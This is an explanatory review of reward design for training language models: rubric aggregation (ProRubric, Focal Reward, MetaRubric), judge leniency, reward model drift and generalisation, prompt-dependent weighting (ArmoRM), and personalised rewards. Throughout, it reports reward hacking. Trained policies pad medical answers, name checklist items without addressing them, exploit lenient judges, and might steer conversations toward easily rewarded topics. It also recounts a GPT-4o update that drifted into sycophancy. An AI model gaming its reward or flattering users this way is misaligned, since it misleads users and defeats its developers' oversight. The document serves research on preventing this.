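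The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose three of ten equally weighted criteria form a group, and the policy meets them with probabilities of 0.3 for the decision and 0.9 for each of the two easier criteria. If these are independent, the group contributes 0.3 × (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9) to the expected reward. A small improvement in the decision now raises the expected reward three times as much as an equal improvement in either easier criterion, whereas under the sum all three had the same effect. The conditioned length reward described earlier works in a similar way.

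ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, so that the group earns nothing if the answer commits a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. A language model does all this once, before training. The rewards for different groups still add up, so an answer can make up for failing one group by passing another.

### Higher rubric scores and worse medical answers

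The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 300 steps of GRPO, using three random seeds and no drift penalty. It then measured coverage and appropriateness on new questions. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training. One of these criteria is that the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

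With the ordinary weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early; in repeat runs, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

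Two judge models also compared the answers without seeing any rubric. Among the pairs where they had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 66 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-luna did so 94 percent of the time. The problem also appeared in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

Before any training, the researchers measured the incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

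| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, a model could drop the most important advice, mention one more item and still score higher. Grouping removed the reward for mere mentions, but neither kind of grouping gave the key advice close to its real importance. Even under ProRubric, deleting that advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

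### What did the controls rule out?

The researchers repeated the training with different rewards and settings. The table gives averages over three seeds, except for the untrained model.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
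| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, drift penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, drift penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, drift penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Length alone can't explain the fall. Cutting answers by 42 percent hardly changed appropriateness, and ProRubric's answers were longer than these but more appropriate. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this doesn't show that length is harmless.

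Changing the weights did not restore appropriateness at all, which is the most relevant result for fixed weightings. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave needless tests a negative weight. This probably failed because weights only matter when the policy has to choose between criteria. An answer could include the key decision and everything else, and nothing discouraged this until a length penalty began at 4,096 tokens.

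With the weighted sum, a strong drift penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness but removed most of the coverage gain. A weaker penalty worked much better with ProRubric than with the sum. At a penalty of 0.01, ProRubric kept nearly half of its coverage gain and lost only about 6 points of appropriateness.

The choice of evaluation judge changed the size of the effect but not its direction. GPT-5.6-luna scored the untrained model at 33.7, the weighted sum at 14.4 and ProRubric at 20.3. Under the weighted sum, scores fell by 8.2 points when judged by Doubao-lite, a relative of the judge used in training, and by 28.1 when judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a separate check against physicians' labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65), but did worse on complex responses.

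Requiring all criteria in a group to hold wasn't essential. Partial credit for each group gave 36.3, and having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score worked as well as ProRubric. None of these methods scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. Putting all the criteria into a single pass-or-fail group reached 36.9, but coverage was lower. In about two thirds of the response groups in that run, every response received the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from those groups.

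### Did the same thing happen outside medicine?

The researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and writing. They scored appropriateness on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. Training with a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 points in writing.

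Part of the pattern fits the incentives. Naming an item without discussing it earned 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, but little or nothing in writing and science. Science rubrics require things like a specific derivation, which a mention can't satisfy. But adding relevant material that no criterion required earned about as much in writing (18.9) as in dialogue (17.9), so the incentives don't explain why writing improved. The researchers don't settle the question, but they suggest that the writing models may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

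Whether science and dialogue got worse also depends on how much a reader values completeness. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model's answers when they saw no rubric. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained model, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained one. The criterion against unhelpful or repeated material accounted for most of the fall in dialogue scores and for more of the fall in science scores than any other criterion.

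### Is the sum to blame, or the rubric and the judge?

Mahmoud and colleagues had reported a similar reversal in May 2026 but explained it differently. They attributed it to their rubrics, which reward answers for what they include but rarely penalise what should be absent, and to weak judges, which give credit too easily. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two judges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with their panel of stronger judges on 83 percent of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent.

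With the weak judge, the policy increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes. At each checkpoint, the judge credited some criteria that it had marked as unmet at the previous one. By weight, the whole panel rejected 39 percent of these new credits early in medical training and 65 percent by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 86 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Criteria that required something to be present had 90 percent of the rubric weight. The model met 42.5 percent of these after training, up from 27.6 percent, and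 slightly fewer of the rest. This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

Fan and Yoon (2026) tested judges' leniency more directly in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met the criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 percent of the cases it had originally credited, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70 percent.

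*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that how criteria are combined also matters. With the same training judge, grouping the same criteria raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, only about a third of the 28.1 points lost. The results also support the idea that the rubrics were incomplete. Adding a criterion for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within scope and suited the user raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the plain sum. Adding it to ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1, a recovery of 17.1 points. Some of this gain was to be expected, because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test.

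The study's controls do less to rule out the weak-judge explanation than they appear to. The study changed the judge for evaluation, but all its training rewards came from the same model, Doubao-mini. After training with the weighted sum, Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed about 45 percent of all the physicians' positive criteria, up from 27.5 percent before training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the stronger judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality.

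All three causes probably contribute. A sum lets easy criteria make up for hard ones, an incomplete rubric doesn't penalise padding, and a lenient judge makes some criteria easier to meet than they look. The remedies may also interfere with one another. The most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' data, at 33 percent, was giving credit when an answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. Grouping combines many simple criteria into a few multi-part ones, so it probably needs a better judge than a plain checklist does.

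A warning signal may also detect one cause and miss another. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy's own probabilities can show when to stop training with a weak judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those responses without the rubric. With the weak judge, this gap stopped closing at about the point where the panel's scores peaked. With the strong judge, it kept closing to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap can show that the policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete.

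### Can the weights and criteria follow the policy?

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, keep the weighted sum but move weight away from criteria that the policy already meets. They measure each criterion's saturation, P, as its average score (from 0 to 1) in the current group of responses, with the highest-rewarded responses counting most. They then multiply the criterion's original weight by approximately (1 − P)² and rescale all the weights to keep their total the same. If two criteria start with equal weights and have saturations of 0.9 and 0.5, the second ends up with about 25 times the weight of the first.

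The better of two versions of Focal Reward beat the best fixed rule on all six benchmarks with all three models. Average gains ranged from 1.38 to 2.50 points, and responses were shorter. In a separate test, the researchers calculated the new weights once and froze them. The average score on four benchmarks fell from 48.62 to 46.04, about the same as with equal weights (46.15). The benefit therefore came from continuing to adjust the weights during training.

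Two of the fixed rules in this comparison resemble the idea behind ProRubric. One withholds reward if a response breaks a hard rule, and the other concentrates on the lowest-scoring criterion. Both averaged 2.7 to 5.1 points below the weighted sums, depending on the model, perhaps because strict rules discard too much of the learning signal, as the single pass-or-fail group did. These results are compatible with ProRubric's because the benchmarks don't isolate the loss of appropriateness that ProRubric was designed to prevent.

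Focal Reward also relies on low scores meaning that the policy needs to improve. Responses may score low on a criterion because the judge can't recognise when they meet it, and giving that criterion more weight would then mostly add noise.

MetaRubric changes the judging as well as the weights. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports its claims, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. After each stage of training, MetaRubric adds weight to criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. A language model also rewrites unclear criteria. The system accepts a new wording only if it keeps the original meaning and improves agreement with stronger judges on separate responses.

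On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, MetaRubric scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than GRPO with a fixed judge and rubric. Most of that margin may come from something other than MetaRubric's adaptive rubric, because the best of three other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of its score. Each result also comes from a single run.

Fan and Yoon then trained a new model from the start on the final version of the rubric. Its score on HealthBench-Hard rose only from 8.83 to 9.04, whereas ordinary GRPO with the original rubric had reached 10.56 and the full method 13.02. The three ranked in the same order on a dental imaging benchmark, with 21.78 for the final rubric, 23.18 for the original and 26.35 for the full method. A rubric adapted to a policy late in training may therefore work poorly for an untrained one, though other differences between the runs could also explain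 the gap.

### Can the reward model follow the policy?

For a learned reward, the most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. This tightens the coverage bound. If half of the training data come from the current policy, no response can be more than twice as common under the policy as in the data, so C is at most √2. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the mixed data, the limit in the earlier example falls from 0.5 to 0.14. But human labels are expensive, and the policy starts to move away from the new data as soon as training resumes.

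Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons instead. They retrain the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to generate. For each response in a pair, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the original one, then multiply the two ratios to get the pair's weight. A pair gets a weight of 16 if both responses are four times as likely as before, and 0.25 if both are half as likely.

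In theory, every policy update requires a new reward model. In practice, they trained the policy on 100,000 samples, retrained the reward model, and repeated this once or twice. They also measured drift from the policy at the start of each stage instead of from the original model. The table shows how often a gold reward model rated the trained model's response above a reference response. The standard method is GRPO for the largest model and PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, for the others.

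| Task and model | Standard method | With correction, three stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge in the summary task, the figure rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

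In one set of runs, the new reference for the drift penalty accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. PPO scored 59.6 percent, PPO with the new reference but the old reward model scored 67.5, and the full method scored 71.7. Simply weakening the original penalty didn't match the full method.

The weights were also far milder than the theory requires. Exact weights vary so much that a few pairs can dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. This step alone reduces the weight of a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to about 1.1. The retrained reward model may therefore differ only modestly from an uncorrected one, and the results are better evidence for training in stages than for this particular correction.

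The method needs no new labels, but each stage requires training another reward model and restarting the part of PPO that estimates future reward. Retraining more often, after 25,000 or 50,000 samples, gave worse results, probably because those estimates had too little time to recover. The developer also needs the original policy's probability for every response in the comparison data, which may not be available if the data came from several models. Reweighting can only emphasise responses that someone has already compared. If the policy produces a kind of answer that is absent from the data, the developer will need new judgements to tell whether it is good.

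## Do reward models hold up on new prompts and users, and do weights set by context help?

Reweighting or replacing comparisons keeps a reward model up to date with the policy, but the prompts and the people can change too.

### A new source of prompts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained reward models on Skywork80K, a set of preference comparisons, and tested them on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. They used each reward model to train a small policy with PPO, without a drift penalty, and to pick the best of up to 405 responses per prompt from an unchanged policy (best-of-n sampling). A gold model trained on all of Unified-Feedback scored the results.

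Two methods designed to prevent reward hacking did not do so consistently. GRM trains the reward model to keep generating text while it learns to score, which should preserve its general knowledge. Its gold score rose under PPO but fell in best-of-n sampling as the number of responses grew. ODIN learns separate scores for quality and length so that a developer can discard the length score. Its gold score rose slightly in best-of-n sampling but fell under PPO.

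When the prompts came from the same source as the reward model's training data, PPO against an ordinary reward model or GRM still raised the gold score at first and lowered it later, so the new prompts weren't the only cause of the decline. When the reward models used Mistral-7B instead of the smaller Gemma-2B, neither showed clear reward hacking on the new prompts. The size of the reward model may therefore matter as much as where the prompts come from.

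Zhang and colleagues' method, SMORM, gives one language model two outputs. One is an ordinary preference score, trained with the Bradley-Terry formula on comparisons between responses. The other predicts human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Both are linear functions of the same internal features, so training either output changes the features the other uses. SMORM's gold score rose steadily in both tests on the new prompts.

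The team also measured how often several reward models picked the response that people preferred. The table gives the percentages for models trained on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. HHH-Alignment tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench contains multi-turn conversations.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback (same source) | HHH-Alignment (new source) | MT-Bench (new source) |
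| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| SMORM, preference score only | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

SMORM was well ahead on HHH-Alignment but tied with GRM on MT-Bench, where the ensemble did slightly better than both. The ordinary model was about as accurate on the new sources as on the old one, but the three tests may differ in difficulty, which could hide a loss of accuracy caused by the shift.

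### Why do attribute ratings help a preference score?

A comparison records which response won, but not why. If the winners in the training data also tend to be longer and more complex, a reward model can predict most comparisons from length and complexity. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this in the policies they trained. With the ordinary reward model, responses became more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. With SMORM, ratings for all five attributes rose. These ratings came from SMORM's own attribute output, so they aren't independent evidence, although the gold scores moved the same way.

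Attribute ratings make this shortcut harder to use, because the shared features also have to predict correctness when it differs from length. Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound. If r_s is the preference score and r_m the average of the predicted attributes, then

r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε

where c and ε are constants that depend on the training data. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, a response with a preference score of 2 must have an average predicted attribute score of at least 0.7. A policy that raises its preference score therefore also raises the minimum for its attributes. The proof assumes that the preferred responses tend to have higher attribute ratings overall, and the bound means little if ε is large. It also concerns predicted attributes, which can be wrong on unfamiliar responses.

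Extra training data may also explain SMORM's better results. In the accuracy tests, SMORM was trained on HelpSteer2's rated responses as well as the comparisons, while the baselines were trained only on the comparisons. In the policy tests on new prompts, the team kept only rated responses that were also in the preference data, so SMORM had no additional responses, although it still had the ratings. The team also trained two separate models on the same data and averaged their scores. This combination beat GRM and ODIN, but in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the ordinary reward model because the separate attribute model was weak.

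SMORM's preference score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, so a developer can benefit from attribute ratings during training without choosing weights for them afterwards. The preference score still contains a weighting, but the developer can no longer read or adjust it.

### When a weaker model supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use another model's judgements. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied labelling models that are weaker than the models they train. They trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of a dataset with its real labels. The teacher then assigned probability labels to the other half, and a larger model, the student, was trained only on those labels. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, training each student on one dataset and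 testing it on all three of the same kind.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the student was than its teacher. SEAM has the stronger model write out principles and reasons before the weaker one chooses a label. ANCHOR is Le and colleagues' own method.

| Student and method | Training dataset | Gain on the same dataset | Gain on other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | Anthropic Harmless | +1.48 | RAIL +0.52 |
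| Llama-3.1-8B, SEAM | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | Anthropic Helpful +9.95, UltraFeedback +6.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, ANCHOR | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | Anthropic Helpful −2.61, UltraFeedback +4.69 |

Such failures are especially hard to see with one common measure, which divides the student's gain over its teacher by the gain of an equally large model trained on real labels. In one run on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, this figure was 1,537 percent, yet on Anthropic Harmless the student was 0.39 points less accurate than its teacher. A percentage that large is possible only if real labels brought very little improvement, which puts the divisor close to zero.

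ANCHOR penalises changes to the student's internal features during training. It compares the features for each word of a response with those from a frozen copy of the original model, and adds the average squared difference, times a fixed coefficient, to the loss. This resembles the drift penalty on a policy, but applies to the reward model. Among students trained on UltraFeedback, ANCHOR raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, so it often helps but isn't reliable.

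These results mix input shift with preference shift, because the datasets differ in their prompts and response styles and in who labelled them and under what instructions. If the raters behind two datasets disagree about how much detail is helpful, no single reward model can fit both sets of labels, however well its features transfer. Le and colleagues also measured only accuracy and did not train a policy on the rewards.

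### Does a score mean the same thing on another prompt?

Developers also use reward models to filter data, by scoring responses to many prompts and keeping the responses that score above a threshold. That requires a score of 3 to mean about the same on every prompt. Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure this, because it leaves the zero point for each prompt arbitrary.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how well such filtering works. They pooled the responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts and, for each of six reward models, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. The human helpfulness ratings of the kept responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. A random selection would have averaged 2.83, and the 30 percent with the highest human ratings would have averaged 3.73.

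They then removed each prompt's general level by subtracting the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The general level therefore carries useful information, even though preference training doesn't require it to.

Selection improved further when small reward models, trained on groups of four rated responses, also learned to match each group's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with this goal was slightly less accurate within prompts than the one trained without it (75.3 against 76.1 percent), but the responses it selected were rated 0.118 points higher. A benchmark that compares responses only within prompts would therefore have scored the worse selector higher. A preliminary fine-tuning test found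 no difference between centred and raw filtering, so better selection may not always lead to a better policy.

Score thresholds carried over poorly from one dataset to another. Thresholds that kept 30 percent of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six reward models. Some increase is reasonable because newer language models wrote most of HelpSteer2's responses. But the reward models' scores varied more with the prompt than human ratings did. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the scores, while average human ratings on HelpSteer2 hardly differed from prompt to prompt. Differences in how the two datasets collected ratings could also contribute.

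The extra responses weren't necessarily bad. When the researchers set a separate threshold to limit the share of responses rated below 2, that share stayed within five percentage points on the new dataset for four of the six models. GRPO avoids this problem because it subtracts the average reward of the responses to each prompt. The thresholds and floors discussed earlier don't avoid it, so developers should recheck them whenever the prompts change.

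### GPT-4o and the change of judges

The GPT-4o update from the first section, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, changed both the judges and the mix of rewards. OpenAI said that the user ratings it added as a reward can favour agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the model's shift towards flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they may have been enough to cause the shift.

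For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the new signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. At a weight of 0.4, the new signal adds 0.2 to the flattering answer's relative score, so the honest answer still scores 0.1 higher overall. Now suppose a different change makes flattering answers more polished, which halves the honest answer's lead on the main reward to 0.15. The honest answer would still score higher with this change alone, but with both changes the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher. These numbers are illustrative because the real weights remain unpublished.

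OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The small user trial couldn't make up for this, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward. OpenAI launched the update despite its expert testers' doubts. It later said it would treat behavioural problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, and take interactive testing more seriously.

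The case shows that developers can't assume the old balance of rewards still holds when they add a new group of judges. This doesn't make user feedback a bad signal, since a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong.

### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

If one set of weights can't suit every prompt, a model could choose the weights for each one:

R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) rₖ(x, y)

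The only change from the ordinary weighted sum is that each weight now depends on the prompt x. The best-known early example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They argue that safety should have a large weight on prompts that could easily lead to unsafe responses, and less weight on requests for help with mathematics.

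ArmoRM works in three steps.

1. A linear layer on top of a frozen reward model predicts 19 scores for each response, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and code readability. It learned them from eight datasets of ratings, all converted to a scale from 0 to 1.
2. A correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, because most of the scores rise with length.
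3. A small neural network, called the gate, reads the model's internal summary of the prompt and produces 19 weights. The weights can't be negative and always sum to one. The total reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores.

Wang and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained the gate on ten datasets of comparisons to set weights that made the preferred responses score higher. They gave it no labels showing which prompts were risky.

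Weights that depend on the prompt can satisfy requirements that no fixed weights can. Suppose that on a risky prompt, one answer scores 0.3 higher on correctness and 0.4 lower on safety than a more cautious answer. The cautious answer gets the higher total score only if the safety weight is more than 0.75 times the correctness weight. On a mathematics prompt, the better answer scores 0.2 higher on correctness but 0.3 lower on safety than an answer with a needless warning. The better answer gets the higher total score only if the safety weight is less than 0.67 times the correctness weight. No fixed ratio meets both conditions, but a gate that sets the weights for each prompt could use a safety-to-correctness ratio of 2 for the first prompt and 0.1 for the second.

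The mathematics half of this example depends on a flaw in the safety score. If both answers were equally safe and the score reflected this, the safety weight wouldn't matter. Gating therefore helps partly by giving less weight to scores that are unreliable on a particular kind of prompt. A better safety score would provide the same benefit without a gate.

### Did the gate beat fixed weights?

Wang and colleagues did make this comparison, using the same 19 scores, verbosity correction and training setup. For the fixed version, they learned one set of weights for all prompts. The table gives both versions' accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. The overall score gives half weight to the last category, which collects older test sets.

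| Category | Fixed weights | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 84.9 | 89.0 |

ArmoRM's gate improved the overall score by 4.1 points over fixed weights. The reward model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen features scored 83.6, so most of ArmoRM's improvement over that model came from the gate rather than from its 19 scores. The gain was small on safety, the example that motivated the design, and largest on hard chat, where the paired responses are difficult to tell apart. Fixed weights did slightly better on ordinary chat.

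This is good evidence that a gate can help on familiar kinds of prompt, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones. The ten training datasets that Wang and colleagues list include 80,000 pairs on step-by-step mathematical reasoning, 157,000 on helpfulness and harmlessness, and others on safety and code. RewardBench's main categories therefore weren't new to the gate, even where the individual prompts were. Nearly all the data were in English, and the team didn't train a policy with either version of the reward. A stricter test would train the gate without one kind of prompt, such as safety, and then check whether it still beat fixed weights on that kind.

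### How can a gate fail?

A gate that confidently misclassifies a prompt can do more harm than a fixed compromise ratio. Suppose someone hides a dangerous request inside a chemistry calculation, and the gate gives it the mathematics ratio of 0.1. The dangerous answer is again 0.3 more correct and 0.4 less safe than the safe one. Measured in units of the correctness weight, it gains 0.3 and loses only 0.04, so it scores well above the safe answer. With a fixed ratio of 0.7, it would gain 0.3 and lose 0.28, nearly a tie, and a modest increase in the safety weight would reverse the result. The agents trained with RUBAS, the recipe in the first section, avoided this problem because their training tasks were labelled by type, whereas a gate has to infer the type from the prompt.

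In long conversations, ArmoRM counts the earlier turns as part of the prompt, including those the policy wrote. A policy trained on whole conversations could therefore learn to steer them towards topics where the gate's weights make high rewards easy to get. Berliner's backgammon program had the same fault, as it avoided crossing into phases with less favourable scoring. Training on single responses doesn't create this incentive, because the policy can't change the prompt it is answering.

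ArmoRM's verbosity correction doesn't depend on the prompt at all. For each score, Wang and colleagues chose a coefficient λₖ so that

rₖ − λₖ × verbosity

had no rank correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset, UltraFeedback. The coefficients then stayed the same for every other dataset, so the part of ArmoRM that deals with length is itself a fixed weighting.

Suppose helpfulness and verbosity scores have equal spread and a Pearson correlation of 0.6 on the reference data. Subtracting 0.6 times the verbosity score from the helpfulness score gives a corrected score that is uncorrelated with verbosity. If the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity is only 0.2 on new data, the same subtraction gives the corrected score a correlation of −0.38 with verbosity, so it penalises long answers. If the correlation rises to 0.8, some of the preference for length remains. Such changes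 are realistic, given how much the link between verbosity and helpfulness weakened between NVIDIA's two HelpSteer datasets.

Tests on another benchmark, RM-Bench, suggest that the correction is incomplete. The better answer is the more detailed one in its easy pairs and the more concise one in its hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that ArmoRM chose correctly in 82.5 percent of easy pairs but only 50.1 percent of hard ones, which is no better than chance. The other eight reward models they list scored between 44.0 and 56.1 percent on the hard pairs, four of them above ArmoRM and four below.

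### Several reward experts for raters who disagree

ArmoRM's gate chooses among named criteria. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to disagreements between raters. Its reward model for simulated robots contains four "experts", each of which scores a recorded movement differently, and a gate that blends the four scores depending on the movement. The experts specialise during training instead of being assigned criteria, and a penalty prevents the gate from relying on only one of them.

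PrefMoE with a single expert is identical to an earlier model, PrefMMT, so comparing the two isolates the effect of adding experts. On six walking and running tasks, policies trained on the rewards averaged 77.4 with one expert and 84.3 with four (higher is better). On five robot-arm tasks, success rates differed little, at 73.4 percent with one expert and 74.6 percent with four.

Yuan and colleagues tested how well reward models tolerate label noise and disagreement among raters. When they reversed an extra 30 percent of the labels, the model with four experts kept 88 percent of its original score, compared with 74 percent for the single expert. When they increased the number of raters from 10 to 100 without adding comparisons, the single expert got much worse and PrefMoE hardly changed. Both tests trained new reward models on altered labels, and neither held back a task or a group of raters,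 so the gate's behaviour in unfamiliar settings remains untested.

The gate also takes no information about the user, so two people who want opposite things from the same movement get the same blend of experts. Because the blend depends on the movement, a policy could learn to move in ways that shift weight to the expert that gives the highest rewards. The policies in these experiments learned from a fixed set of recorded movements, which limits how far they could exploit this.

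### Learning a new person's weights from a few choices

A reward model needs some information about a new user to adapt to them. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a transformer a list of a person's past choices and ask it to predict the next one. The model's parameters don't change, so a new user requires no retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features with personal weights, and they consider people whose weights are unlike any seen in training.

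A simple version of this model can provably fail for some people, even with unlimited examples. To summarise a person's choices, it takes the difference in features between the two responses in each comparison, multiplies it by +1 or −1 depending on the choice, and averages the results. It then converts this average into weights with a fixed linear formula.

Suppose a person gives correctness a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1. In each pair, one response is better by one unit on correctness and equally likely to be better or worse by one unit on brevity. When both criteria favour the same response, its reward is higher by 5, and the person chooses it 99.3 percent of the time. When they conflict, the more correct response is ahead by 3, and the person chooses it 95.3 percent of the time. On average, the chosen response beats the rejected one by 0.946 on correctness and 0.041 on brevity,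 a ratio of 23 to 1 instead of the true 4 to 1. For someone with milder preferences, weighted 0.4 and 0.1, the same calculation gives about 4.1 to 1, so a single linear formula can't correct the ratios for both people.

Sun and colleagues add the time each choice took. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In one standard model of decision-making, dividing the average choice by the average decision time gives a number proportional to the strength of the preference. In the example, the person would take about a third less time when the criteria agree than when they conflict. The division would then give strengths in the ratio 5 to 3, which imply the correct weights of 4 and 1. They report that using response times substantially improved predictions under preference shift, on both simulated data and records of real human decisions.

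The paper describes the failure as a basic limit of binary choices, but its proof covers only a single layer with a linear formula. If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a more flexible model could recover the reward gaps from unlimited choices, because frequencies of 99.3 and 95.3 percent correspond to gaps of 5 and 3. But it takes many comparisons to tell those frequencies apart, and an adaptive system gets only a few per person, so response times could still be valuable. They would need careful handling for language models, where the time also depends on how long the responses are and whether the reader was paying attention.

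### Can a reward model follow a written profile?

Users could also state their values in words. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can use such statements. The study built 288 user profiles by combining 18 sets of values, taken from answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as concise or verbose and warm or cold. Each model received a profile and two responses, and had to choose the one the user would prefer. The benchmark contains 165,888 such choices, based on 24 conversations.

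The best model was right 42 percent of the time without a profile and about 75 percent with the full profile, which contained roughly 200 statements about values and four about style. Given only the statements relevant to the question, it was right more than 99 percent of the time. The models could apply a relevant preference but often failed to find it among the others. A gate must also work out which criteria matter for a given prompt.

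When a user's values and style preferences favoured different responses, the models tended to follow the style preferences. Without a profile, they also tended to favour secular values and verbose, confident language. A developer who supplies a profile therefore has to overcome the weights the model already has.

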